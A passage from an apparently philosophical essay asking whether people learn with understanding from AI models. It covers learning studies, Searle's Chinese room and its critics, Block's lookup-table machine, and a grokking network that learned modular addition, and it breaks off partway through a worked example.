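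GPT-4's mistakes may have contributed, since it got only about half of these problems right and some pupils may have practised bad methods. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so they would probably do less harm in this way. But pupils are also more tempted to copy from a model that is nearly always right.

Adults show something similar when they learn about everyday subjects. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In a typical task, people used either a chatbot like ChatGPT or an ordinary web search to read about a subject such as growing vegetables, then wrote advice for a friend. The chatbot users reported shallower knowledge, even when both groups had seen the same core facts. In one experiment, 1,501 people rated the advice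 without knowing where it came from. They found the chatbot users' advice less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

Melumad and Yun's explanation is that people who search the web have to find sources, compare them and put the pieces together, whereas people who read a summary skip that work. This fits the standard view of testimony, on which hearers have to make the connections themselves. But the experiments measure understanding rather loosely. Part of the evidence is what participants said about their own knowledge, and nobody tested whether they could grow vegetables. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* adds that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. People who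 were about to plant a garden might have asked the chatbot more questions.

### Results that point the other way

Other experiments have found that people do learn from models. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a 2024 study of 274 participants, people who received ChatGPT's help on mathematics problems improved by 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for people who received none. Learning gains from human tutors' hints did not differ significantly from those from ChatGPT's. The help was part of a fixed exercise, and learners could not give the model a whole page of problems to solve.

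Averages over many studies are also mostly favourable. *The calculator analogy* cites four large meta-analyses from 2025 which all found that students who used language models tended to do better, with important caveats. However, results vary a lot between studies. For example, *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, a 2026 review, combined 12 trials of personalised learning aids built on language models. The 955 students in them gained about half a standard deviation in theoretical knowledge on average. But a further trial's result would probably fall somewhere between −0.81 and 1.88 standard deviations, a range from considerable harm to enormous benefit, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

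*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, another meta-analysis from 2026, found that the version of the model made no significant difference to learning outcomes, although GPT-4 does better than GPT-3.5 on tests of reasoning. This is probably because the exercises rarely needed more than the older model could do. The comparison does not include the much stronger models of 2026, but it is hard to see why a pupil who copies an answer would learn more because a stronger model produced it.

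The newest experiments suggest that how much people learn from a model depends a good deal on what they ask it for. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar code library, some of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, and the others averaged 67 per cent. The assistant's users were not significantly faster at the task either. Those who asked it conceptual questions, or had it explain the code it wrote, tended to do better than those who only took the code. But they chose to ask, so they may have been more motivated or more able to begin with. A working paper of June 2026, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, described in FutureEd's *From the Field*, also links students' use of AI to poorer learning, but it has not yet passed peer review.

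### Why a learner may not notice

People often can't tell when they have failed to understand something, so they don't know to go back and ask again. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that the pupils who used AI in the Turkish experiment, even the high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning.

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described a general form of this mistake in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). They asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood how things like zips, flush toilets and locks work, then asked them to write a full step-by-step explanation of some of them. People lowered their ratings after trying to write an explanation, and again after trying to answer a question that depended on knowing the mechanism. Rozenblit and Keil call people's belief that they can explain things in much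 more detail than they can the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

How overconfident people were depended on the subject. When Rozenblit and Keil asked about the capitals of countries, the ratings fell much less. When they asked about procedures, such as how to bake biscuits, or about the plots of films, the ratings did not fall. People seem to know fairly well which procedures they can carry out. The rote calculator would be right to give himself a 7 for multiplying by halving and doubling, but he might wrongly give himself a high mark for understanding why the method works.

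Rozenblit and Keil offer several reasons for the illusion, and two of them apply to someone learning from a model. People can work out a lot about a device while looking at it, and they mistake what they can see for what they know. A learner with a clear explanation on the screen could make the same mistake, because she can follow every line while it is there. People also rarely have to explain how things work, so they seldom discover that they can't. By contrast, when someone gets a procedure wrong, the error usually shows in the result. The rote calculator gets a wrong total if he forgets to cross out a row, but he can get the right total without knowing why he crosses it out.

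Web search may take more work than reading a summary, as Melumad and Yun argue, but it too can leave people overestimating what they know. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil found that people who had just looked up explanations online rated themselves better at explaining *unrelated* subjects than people who hadn't. They seemed to confuse having access to knowledge with having it.

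The same research suggests an easy way for a learner to check her understanding, which is to close the chat window and write out the explanation. Rozenblit and Keil's participants rated their own understanding lower after trying to write explanations. The attempt wouldn't give the learner the missing reason, but she would at least know that she needed one.

### When did answers turn into skill?

In the more successful cases, the learner usually had a move or an answer of her own to compare with the model's. The grandmasters spent a long time on each puzzle and committed to an answer before they saw AlphaZero's line. The Go professionals could check positions from their own games with a program and see how much worse their move was. The GPT Base pupils could ask for the answer without first working out their own, and the chatbot users in Melumad and Yun's experiments did not need to attempt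 a synthesis before they read one.

Seeing alternatives also helped. A continuation from AlphaZero's search includes the opponent's replies, so it shows some of the reasons for the first move to someone who can read it. Schut and colleagues chose top grandmasters because they suspected that only people at the edge of human knowledge could learn from bare examples, and said that other players might need different teaching. A beginner who saw the same lines would have been like Pritchard's son, who heard that faulty wiring had caused the fire but had nothing to connect it to.

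No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time. The grandmasters differ from the schoolchildren in age, ability and motivation as well as in how they used a model. GPT Tutor both gave hints and withheld answers, so nobody knows which of the two prevented the harm to pupils. The school experiment shows that whether the same model leaves pupils worse off can depend on what it lets them skip, but not that making them do the work produces more skill than a textbook would.

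### Is skill without a stated reason understanding?

Suppose a grandmaster who has learned from a model now finds moves she would have missed before, in positions she has never seen, but can't say what she learned. Being right about new cases is not enough for understanding, because someone who does arithmetic by rote also gets new sums right. But that person can follow a rule without thinking about why it works. Nobody gave the grandmaster a rule, so she has to see what matters in each position, and she seems to have grasped at least some of the reasons her moves work.

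But she might have learned only to respond to how the puzzles look. Perhaps the new ones resemble the old ones in some way that usually goes with AlphaZero's kind of move, and she recognises the resemblance without knowing the reason for the move. She would then be more like the classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them. She would do well on the test but go wrong in positions where the resemblance was present without the reason, or the reverse.

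The bishop puzzle suggests a way to tell the two apart. A researcher could show the player the later position twice, once with Black's pawn advanced and once with it on its starting square, and ask each time whether she would give up the queen. If she sacrifices it both times, she has learned a pattern. If she sacrifices it only when the pawn has advanced, and makes similar distinctions in other positions, she is responding to what the sacrifice depends on, whether or not she can put it into words. Schut and colleagues did not test this, but they propose letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and study its replies. That would make such comparisons easy.

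A player who passed this test without giving reasons would have an important part of understanding why, because she could reason about changed cases, which the rote calculator can't do. She would still lack the ability to explain, which is also on Hills's list, so it seems fair to say that she partly understands. The real grandmasters probably understood more about individual moves, since they could give reasons for some of them. It is impossible to say how much the Go professionals understood, because the researchers had only records of their moves, not their reasons.

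## If a person carried out the model's whole procedure by hand, would anyone understand?

In 1948 the computer scientist Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a program written in ordinary language for a person to carry out with pencil and paper. He wrote one that played chess. Among other things, it gave points to each possible move, such as half a point for a check and one point for a threat of mate. Turing did the sums himself and chose his moves accordingly, taking more than half an hour for each. Playing this way, he beat a beginner and lost to a colleague.

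Turing could play chess, but a person following his instructions by hand wouldn't need to know how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that a move like "N–QB7" could be a meaningless string to the person writing it down. Suppose someone who has never heard of chess sits alone in a room, follows the instructions and pushes the resulting strings under the door. People outside, who play the moves on a board, would conclude that somebody in the room knows chess, even though the operator wouldn't know that there was a game.

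The grandmasters and schoolchildren who learned from models adopted only a few moves or answers, while an operator carries out the whole procedure. If doing what a model does were enough to understand something, he should understand it. But unlike the man who multiplies by rote and knows that he is multiplying, the operator doesn't know what task he is performing.

### Searle's Chinese room

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) used language instead of chess. Searle was responding to claims about a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds that it is burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could answer correctly because it contained general information about restaurants. Some researchers said that such a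 program literally understood the story. Searle called their view "strong AI", as opposed to "weak AI", which treats programs only as useful tools for studying the mind.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with a large amount of Chinese writing and a set of rules, in English, for matching Chinese symbols to one another by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he looks up which symbols to pass back. He doesn't know that they call what they send in "questions" and what he sends out "answers". The rules are so good, and he has become so quick at using them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. They also send him questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. Both sets of answers look equally good from outside, but he has no idea what the Chinese ones are about.

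The argument, close to the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, is short:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines. He denies only that running a program is enough by itself for thinking. He also allows that understanding comes in degrees, since he understands French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he thinks a computer doesn't understand a story at all.

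Searle's argument is about knowing what words mean, which is more basic than understanding why something is so. But nobody understands an explanation without knowing what it is about. So if Searle is right that running a program can't give anyone an understanding of Chinese, it also can't give anyone an understanding of why the even rows go.

A large language model multiplies and adds numbers instead of matching shapes, but a person could do each step on paper, so Searle's thought experiment still applies. Searle also considered a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. In his version, a man replaces the computer and opens and closes valves in an enormous set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

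### The man who memorises the rule book

The most common objection is the systems reply. Its defenders agree that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they think the whole system does. That system includes the man, the rules, the store of symbols and the scratch paper. The man is like the central processor in an ordinary computer, which is one chip among many, and nobody expects that chip to understand anything.

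Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do every calculation in his head. He could then work outdoors, without the room, and the whole system would be inside him. He would reply perfectly well to the Chinese word for hamburger, but he still wouldn't know that it refers to hamburgers. Searle concludes that if the man doesn't understand, the system can't either, because it is just a part of him.

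This man takes over as much from the model as any learner could. He has memorized the whole program, so he could solve new problems without the model. If someone asked him in Chinese why halving and doubling gives the right answer, he would explain it correctly, and he would also answer a follow-up question about dividing by three. His Chinese answers would show all six of the abilities on Hills's list. But if someone asked him the same question in English, he might know only that he has to cross out the even rows.

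Searle thinks this sort of case shows that good answers don't prove understanding. His opponents could reply that the examiner tested two different candidates, one in each language, and that only one of them failed.

Searle considered a version of this suggestion, on which the man contains one subsystem that understands English and another that understands Chinese. He replied that the two are not even remotely alike, because the English one knows that the stories are about restaurants, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But that describes what the *man* knows about the symbols. Searle's opponents already accept that the man knows no more than this, and are asking whether something else in him does. Their objection seems fair, and so does Searle's complaint that they insist, without argument, that the system must understand.

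Searle also thinks that the systems reply would prove too much. A stomach has an input, an output and, at some level of description, a program in between, so by the same reasoning it would understand too. The obvious objection is that stomachs don't answer questions. Searle says that the Chinese symbols carry information only for the people outside, who could interpret the contents of a stomach as information too if they liked. But it is hard to believe that anyone could interpret digestion so that it sensibly answered whatever a Chinese speaker asked next. Still, an input, an output and a program are clearly not enough for understanding, and defenders of the systems reply need to explain which programs produce it.

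### From the part to the whole, and back again

Bill's not understanding Chinese doesn't show that a system with Bill in it doesn't understand Chinese. Ned Block makes the point with the example that Bill's company may have sold uranium to North Korea even if Bill never has. The example appears in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Block's Reply*, which arranges passages from Block and Searle as a dialogue. Jack Copeland also objects to this step from part to whole. He thinks the mistake is even more obvious when a hall full of people share the work, because nobody would expect any one of them to understand what they produce together.

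When the man memorises everything, Searle has to reason in the other direction, from the whole to the part, and argue that nothing inside the man understands because the man doesn't. Copeland rejects this too. He says that parts of our brains solve the equations that enable us to catch a cricket ball, though plenty of good fielders could not solve those equations themselves. The example shows that a part of a person can do something the person can't, but not that it can *understand* something the person doesn't. Searle could reply that whatever solves the equations understands them no better than his adding machine understands sums.

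Block adds that memorising the rule book doesn't get rid of the system. The man used to copy symbols from one piece of scratch paper to another, and now he copies them from one imagined piece to another. He serves as both the processor and the paper, so if the original system understood Chinese, there is no reason the memorised one shouldn't.

Margaret Boden thinks that Searle looks for understanding at the wrong level. We say that a person sees bean sprouts or understands English, not that her brain does. The brain makes these things possible. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* (Loginov, Vasilyev and colleagues, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which a native Chinese speaker's neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons, stop working. A tiny demon takes over, running from neuron to neuron and passing on each signal exactly as the chemicals would have done.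 The speaker talks as well as before, and even Searle would seem to have to agree that she still understands Chinese. It doesn't matter whether the demon understands it, and perhaps the same is true of the person who carries out the model's procedure by hand.

But we knew that this woman understood Chinese before the demon arrived. In Searle's room, we are still trying to find out whether anyone understands Chinese. Searle could also answer, as Loginov and colleagues suggest, that the woman still sees, moves and acts among the things she talks about. The robot reply tries to give a program the same advantage by connecting it to cameras and limbs.

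John Haugeland criticises how Searle uses his imagination. Searle asks what it would be like for him to consciously carry out the steps that are supposed to produce another mind. If they did produce one, Searle would only be carrying out the steps and the thoughts would belong to the other mind, so he could not expect to find them by noticing what he himself is thinking.

In 1984 David Cole reversed the thought experiment by imagining that each of his own neurons was conscious and knew that it was squirting chemicals at its neighbours. The neurons would find it very hard to believe that this produced somebody who understood English. Even if they thought only in Chinese, he would not be a Chinese speaker. The neurons would be wrong about what they were producing, so we should be wary when an operator is equally sure that his own work produces no understanding.

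### Could there be someone else?

Some philosophers think that running the program might create a further mind, and that this mind would understand, rather than the man or the whole system of man, rules and paper. This is called the virtual mind reply. Similarly, one video game console can run a clever character who speaks only Chinese alongside a stupid one who speaks only English. The console isn't both clever and stupid, so these traits belong to the characters.

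Cole's main argument for this view begins by imagining a wider conversation. Schank's program answered a few questions about a restaurant, but a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker would also have to answer "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies would not be Searle's, because they would not depend on his height, breakfast, memories or opinions. If anyone understands these questions, it is somebody with a different life story.

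Cole then imagines a single program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The answers in each language show quite different memories and beliefs, and include a denial of knowing any of the other language. One mind can't both know Korean and know none, so if there are minds here at all, there are two. Neither can be identical with the one operator, or with the one system that runs the program.

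This identifies who would understand, if anyone does, but doesn't show that anyone does. A novelist who knows Chinese and Korean could write letters from a Chinese character and a Korean character, each ignorant of the other's language, without creating two more minds. The comparison isn't perfect, because the novelist understands what both characters say and the operator understands neither. Something other than the operator's understanding must explain why the answers are good. Searle would say that the program explains this but understands nothing.

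Tim Maudlin and David Chalmers have defended similar views. Maudlin says Searle has done nothing to rule out two separate minds existing at the same time. Chalmers calls the operator a kind of "demon" who merely helps the process along, and whose own consciousness is irrelevant. On his account, the room could hold two mental systems in the same physical space.

Block imagines simulating a Chinese speaker as a nine-to-five job. During working hours, you concentrate on the rules and don't try to guess what anything means. If someone speaks to you in English, you give whatever reply the program calls for, perhaps a badly pronounced "No speak English". After five o'clock, you react to Chinese like anyone else who has never learned it. Block concludes, as quoted by Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, that you and the Chinese system share a body. You aren't aware of its thoughts, but that doesn't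 show it has none. He points out that in real cases of multiple personality, one personality is often unaware of the others.

### Is a second mind too implausible?

The psychologist Stevan Harnad debated Searle's argument with Block and two computer scientists, Patrick Hayes and Donald Perlis, in an electronic discussion published as *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (Hayes, Harnad and colleagues, 1992). Harnad's version supposes that running the right program always produces understanding, and that Searle runs it. He then asks whether Searle would understand Chinese, and whether anyone or anything else in Searle would. Harnad answers no to both, and concludes that we should give up the first supposition.

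Harnad doesn't claim to have proved the second "no". But nobody can prove that a stone doesn't understand Chinese either, and we are still right to think it doesn't. To him, a "virtual mind" is just a set of symbols that people can interpret *as if* it had a mind. We usually can't look inside another mind to check, but Harnad compares Searle's story to a periscope because it lets a person take the computer's place and report honestly that he is only following rules.

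Perlis replies that the second "no" only denies the view under attack. People who think that minds are running programs expect understanding to arise at a higher level than the operator's steps. Denying that it does contradicts their view without refuting it. He also asks why there needs to be a man in the room, since one could make the same argument about an ordinary computer and it would be just as weak.

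Perlis is right that the periscope shows us what the operator experiences; nobody had claimed that the operator understands. But Harnad is right that this gives us no reason to believe in a second mind. Perlis accepts this, and says he is attacking a supposed disproof rather than offering a proof.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose also finds a second mind implausible. He imagines a country the size of India carrying out the program, and he can't believe this would bring with it a disembodied understanding that had no effect on the workers' own consciousness. But Cole's conscious neurons would find it just as hard to believe that we have minds, so Penrose's disbelief is weak evidence against a second mind.

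Searle can't infer from the operator's ignorance that the system lacks understanding, because Cole, Maudlin and Block describe where another mind could be. But none of these replies shows that the system does understand. Evidence that it does would have to come from something else, such as the system's behaviour or what goes on inside it, and Searle and his critics disagree about what either could establish.

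### Would the operator pick anything up?

In 2005 Christian Kaernbach tested a miniature Chinese room on real people. He used the rules of a small finite number system, in which adding or multiplying always gives a result within a fixed set of numbers, much as adding hours on a clock always gives another hour on the clock. He replaced the numbers with letters and didn't tell one group what the letters stood for. These participants first worked from a table of rules and then learned the rules by heart, like Searle's man. They mastered the rules but did not report knowing what the letters meant.

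To test the virtual mind reply, Kaernbach also looked for signs of knowledge that the participants had but couldn't report. He compared how long they took over different answers with the times of people who knew they were doing arithmetic. The two patterns were quite similar, as one might expect if the uninformed group were doing arithmetic without realising it. But he could explain the similarity by how much people had to hold in memory and by the way one response primes another, and he found no trace of hidden knowledge.

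The experiment shows that people can memorize a procedure and use it correctly without learning what it is about. It is much weaker evidence against virtual minds. Defenders of that idea are thinking of a program that can hold any conversation in Chinese, so they need not expect a small table of letters to create a mind. Also, Kaernbach measured the participants' own response times, while the virtual minds reply concerns a mind that would not be theirs.

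Loginov and colleagues suspect that a real operator would pick up more than Searle allows. The Chinese characters for one, two and three consist of one, two and three strokes. If somebody sent them into the room and asked for the next in the series, an English speaker could guess that the answer was four. He would then look up the character to send back and so learn what it means. If the exchange were spoken, he might recognise "Coca-Cola". Searle could forbid such clues, but then the room could no longer handle everything a Chinese speaker can.

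This seems a fair objection to a rule book that matches symbols by shape. It is weaker against the calculation inside a language model, because the operator would see no strokes, only long columns of numbers, most of which don't stand for any particular word. Knowing even a hundred characters is also far from understanding a story about a restaurant, and Loginov and colleagues acknowledge that such understanding is partial.

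### Four thousand years for one token

Working by hand at one operation a second, without sleep, a person would need about 4,400 years to produce one token from a language model with 70 billion weights. For each token, the network multiplies every weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes about two operations per weight, or 140 billion in total.

A small sum would take him even longer. If the software cuts "13 × 24 =" into five tokens, he has to put each of them through the network, and he would reach "312" after about 22,000 years. That is an underestimate, because few people can multiply two long decimals in a second. With the halving and doubling columns, the same sum takes about a minute. If he wanted to memorise the weights first, reading through them once at one a second would take 2,200 years.

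Many people working together would be faster. In a story that Anatoly Dneprov published in 1961, 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours in a stadium passing numbers to each other, and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. At one operation a second each, they would have done about 20 million operations. A single token from the 70-billion-weight model takes about 7,000 times as many, which would take the students more than three years. In 1978 Block imagined the population of China doing the work of the neurons in a brain by telephoning one another. If 1.4 billion people shared the operations for one token equally, each would have only 100 to do, and they could finish in less than two minutes, ignoring the time spent passing on results.

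Searle can say that it doesn't matter whether a person could live long enough to carry out the program, because his claim is about what a program can do in principle. Slowness alone also seems a poor reason to deny that a system understands. Someone who takes a year to explain why the even rows go understands it as well as someone who takes a minute.

Experience may differ from understanding here, because it seems to need some continuity in time. Loginov and colleagues describe a planet whose inhabitants simulate, neuron by neuron, a few seconds of David Hume's brain activity as he drinks claret and thinks about induction. Each inhabitant does at most one thing a day, so the simulation takes years. It seems highly implausible that the taste of wine would arise anywhere on the planet, but someone who thinks that minds depend only on how a system is organised could accept that it would.

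The scale of the calculation affects how far we should trust Searle's thought experiment. He asks us to imagine being the operator, and most people probably picture a man with a thick phrase book. Nobody can picture memorizing 70 billion numbers and calculating with them for thousands of years. We can still be confident that the operator wouldn't understand Chinese, since nobody would learn a language by doing multiplications whose purpose they didn't know. We should be much less confident that nothing else in the system would understand it, because that intuition comes from picturing a far simpler case.

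One neuron doesn't understand English, but a great many of them, suitably connected, apparently do. So if a defender of Searle says that 140 billion multiplications involve no understanding because one involves none, the conclusion doesn't follow. But the size of a calculation is no reason to think that it amounts to understanding, since a weather forecast also takes an enormous number of operations.

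### What the operator already understands

The operator does understand the rules. Searle says they are in English and he understands them as well as any other native speaker. A computer's processor has no similar understanding. Hayes explains that an instruction puts the processor into a state that causes certain changes. The processor doesn't read the instruction and obey it, and "following a rule" is only a metaphor for what happens.

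Hayes concludes that the man isn't really running the program, because someone who can get tired and take a nap is only imitating a computer, like a programmer who works through code with a pencil to find a mistake. If so, the man's failure to understand Chinese wouldn't be evidence about computers that do run the program. Perlis objects that computers also interrupt programs and resume them later, and nobody says that the program wasn't running before the interruption. Block sees no reason why a system with a mind can't run a program as genuinely as one without. Their view seems more plausible, because if the man makes no mistakes, every number comes out as it would in a machine, whatever he is thinking about.

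Searle could say that the difference between the man and the processor strengthens his case, since the man has everything the processor has and more, yet doesn't understand Chinese. But nobody expected the processor to understand Chinese either. The difference may also explain why the story is so persuasive. As Boden points out, the man is a conscious agent and the processor isn't. He is the only person in the room, so when he says he doesn't understand, it is natural to conclude that the whole room doesn't either. If we put the processor back in his place, that part still doesn't understand Chinese, but hardly anyone would draw a conclusion from this about the rest of the computer.

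A learner, like the operator, already understands a good deal before she takes over a procedure from a model, though none of what the operator understands is about hamburgers. If the model has any understanding, it has to arise from steps that involve none.

He also can't tell whether the program he is running finds "312" in a stored list or works it out, because he sees only one small step at a time. Searle thinks the difference doesn't matter, because no program is enough for understanding. But anyone who thinks the right program might be enough needs to know which kind a model has learned.

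## Has a model memorised its answers or found the rule behind them?

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block describes a machine that could hold an hour's typed conversation on any subject without having any intelligence. A person can type only a limited amount in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines a team of programmers listing every conversation in which the second speaker's replies are sensible, perhaps by writing down what his Aunt Bertha would say, and storing the list on tape. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. After the person replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

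Block's machine is a lookup table, a stored list that pairs each input with an output, and it does no other computation. If someone asks it for 13 × 24, it types "312" because one of the programmers wrote that answer down. It can also explain why the even rows are crossed out when multiplying by halving and doubling, and what changes when dividing by three instead. Asking the woman who memorised "312" for 14 × 24 would reveal that she hasn't learned the rule. Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though its list has no gaps and no question asked within the hour would reveal that it is only looking up answers.

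### Why it matters where an answer comes from

Block concludes that sensible behaviour isn't enough for intelligence, because how it comes about also matters. He compares his machine to Jones, who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by using each one's moves against the other. Anyone who finds this out will stop thinking of Jones as a genius, although his moves are as good as ever. Similarly, if Block's machine makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to whichever programmer thought of it.

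Block thinks a computer's intelligence can be its own even though people built it. If engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would belong to the machine, much as a child's intelligence is her own however much her parents did to produce it. He also doesn't require the machine to think as people do. If we got on well with Martians and then learned that they process information quite differently from us, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He claims only that certain ways of producing sensible replies, such as looking them up, don't count as intelligence.

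Block admits that he can't say exactly what his machine lacks. He suggests a "richness" of processing that may be related to applying abstract principles. But he doesn't need a full account, just as we don't need a better definition of life to reject one that implies paper clips are alive.

Nobody typed in a language model's answers, so it isn't replaying its programmers' intelligence. But its training text contains many sums and explanations that people wrote. A model that only stored and replayed those would be repeating other people, like Jones.

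### A table too big for the universe

One reply is that nobody could build Block's machine. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe.

He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking a definition of intelligence as only the capacity to reply sensibly, and one imaginable counterexample can refute a definition. That is fair, but the size of the table matters a great deal for machines that exist.

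The computer scientist Stuart Shieber worked out how long such a table could keep a conversation going. English speech carries roughly 5 bits of information per word, or about 17 bits per second, so each extra second makes the table about 100,000 times as large. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, generously assumed that a table filling the whole universe could hold 10²⁰⁰ bits. It would still run out after about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, also accounted for the time a signal needs to travel through the storage, which lowered the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

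A judge can therefore rule out a complete table without looking inside the machine, by holding many one-minute conversations with randomly chosen questions. Shieber puts the chance that a machine able to handle less than half of all possible exchanges would manage three-quarters of 1,000 random ones at about 1 in 10²⁷.

So a language model that converses for an hour on whatever comes up is not Block's machine. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) describes a bolder conclusion that many of Searle's critics draw. They argue that if a compact program could pass for a person, we could explain its small size only by supposing that it contains abstract concepts and abilities to learn and reason, much as a mind does. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it. It would mean that one program could have a mind and another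 lack one, even though they gave identical answers, because of how much storage they used.

Block had considered a similar suggestion, that the definition of intelligence should require a machine to avoid this explosive growth. He points out that the new definition depends on how the machine works inside, so anyone who adopts it concedes his main claim. He also thinks it would count the wrong machines as intelligent. A computer might calculate the movements of every particle in your body and type whatever your fingers would have typed, and it could go on for a decade by solving the same equations repeatedly. In Block's opinion this computer isn't intelligent, because it is only calculating the paths of particles. That is much harder to accept than his verdict on the lookup table, because the simulated particles include those of your brain, and anyone who takes virtual minds seriously will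 suspect that the simulation has a mind.

The argument from size also doesn't show whether a model has memorised a particular answer. A table of all the products of two-digit numbers has only 8,100 entries, and a model with billions of weights has plenty of room for it. Such a model could have memorised the answer to 13 × 24 even if it can hold conversations that no table could store.

### Is understanding a kind of compression?

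Because the table is so long, a short way of producing the same answers may be a sign of understanding. In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld (2019) proposes that someone understands a thing when she has a compact representation of it, which he calls a kernel, and can use the kernel to work out whatever she needs to know about the thing. The imaginary program EQUATION, which calculates falling distances from a formula, fits this description much better than LOOK-UP, which stores them one by one.

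*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) applies a similar idea to neural networks. Freeborn argues that a system understands a property of a thing if it contains an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the thing, and makes reliable predictions. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he counts a regularity as real if some description of it is shorter than a full list of the data and predicts clearly better than chance. A system that has only memorised its examples has no understanding on this account, because it hasn't compressed them. Other systems understand to different degrees, depending on how compactly they capture the way the thing works and how widely their predictions hold.

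You can't tell from a network's size how much compressing it has done. Freeborn describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained neural networks on randomly assigned labels. The networks learned every label, which they could only do by memorising. Yet networks of the same kind, trained on real labels, did well on new examples. So a network with room to memorise everything may still find the pattern if there is one.

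Compression alone can't be enough for understanding, because a zip file is shorter than the original document and understands nothing. Wilkenfeld can reply that the file doesn't use its contents to work anything out. *Compressing Graphs* combines compression with the idea that a person's understanding has the form of a graph, or a set of connected points. On this view, the links between facts matter as well as brevity.

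The man who multiplies by rote is a harder case for the view that compression is enough for understanding. His rule of halving and doubling takes a few lines to write down, replaces an endless table of products, and never fails, so on that view he understands multiplication extremely well. A defender could reply that he has compressed the products but not the reasons for them. The woman who knows that thirteen 24s are one 24, four 24s and eight 24s can get the halving rule, the tripling rule and long multiplication from the same idea, so her knowledge is compact in a way that his isn't. That seems right, but then finding a short rule inside a network shows only that the network has got beyond memorising. Like the man, it might still have the rule without the reasons for it.

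### How one network stopped memorising

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computations inside trained networks by measuring and altering their internal states. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues described a small network that memorised its answers and then found a rule. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat this network as a striking example of understanding.

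The network learned addition modulo 113, in which you add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which becomes 13. There are 12,769 such sums. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on some of them, without giving it the rule, and kept the rest for testing.

The model soon got every training sum right but did badly on the test sums, as a lookup table would. After around 10,000 passes through the training sums, its test accuracy jumped to nearly 100 per cent. One researcher had discovered this effect after leaving a training run going while on holiday. Researchers call the late jump *grokking*, after a word for deep understanding in a novel by Robert Heinlein.

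In these experiments, grokking happened only when training included weight decay, a penalty that grows with the size of the weights. Weight decay favours one compact method over thousands of separately memorised answers.

When Nanda and colleagues examined the trained network, they found that it adds by turning round a circle. Put the numbers from 0 to *P* − 1 at equal distances round a circle, where *P* is the modulus, here 113. One step is an angle of θ = 360°/*P*. The number *a* is then at the angle θ*a*, and its coordinates are cos(θ*a*) and sin(θ*a*). To add *b*, turn by a further θ*b*. School trigonometry gives the coordinates of the new point:

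cos(θ(*a* + *b*)) = cos(θ*a*) cos(θ*b*) − sin(θ*a*) sin(θ*b*)

sin(θ(*a* + *b*)) = sin(θ*a*) cos(θ*b*) + cos(θ*a*) sin(θ*b*)

The network then gives each possible answer *c* a score, which amounts to turning back by *c* and seeing how close this comes to the starting point:

cos(θ(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(θ(*a* + *b*)) cos(θ*c*) + sin(θ(*a* + *b*)) sin(θ*c*)

A cosine reaches its largest value, 1, only at a whole number of full turns. So the score is 1 exactly when *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of *P*, which is when *c* is the right answer. The network never has to subtract 113, because going past the starting point on the circle has the same effect.

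Take 3 + 6 modulo 7, which should be 2. One step is 51.4°. The coordinates of 3 are −0.90 and 0.43, and those of 6 are 0.62 and −0.78. The formulas give

(−0.90 × 0.62) − (0.43 × −0.78) = −0.22

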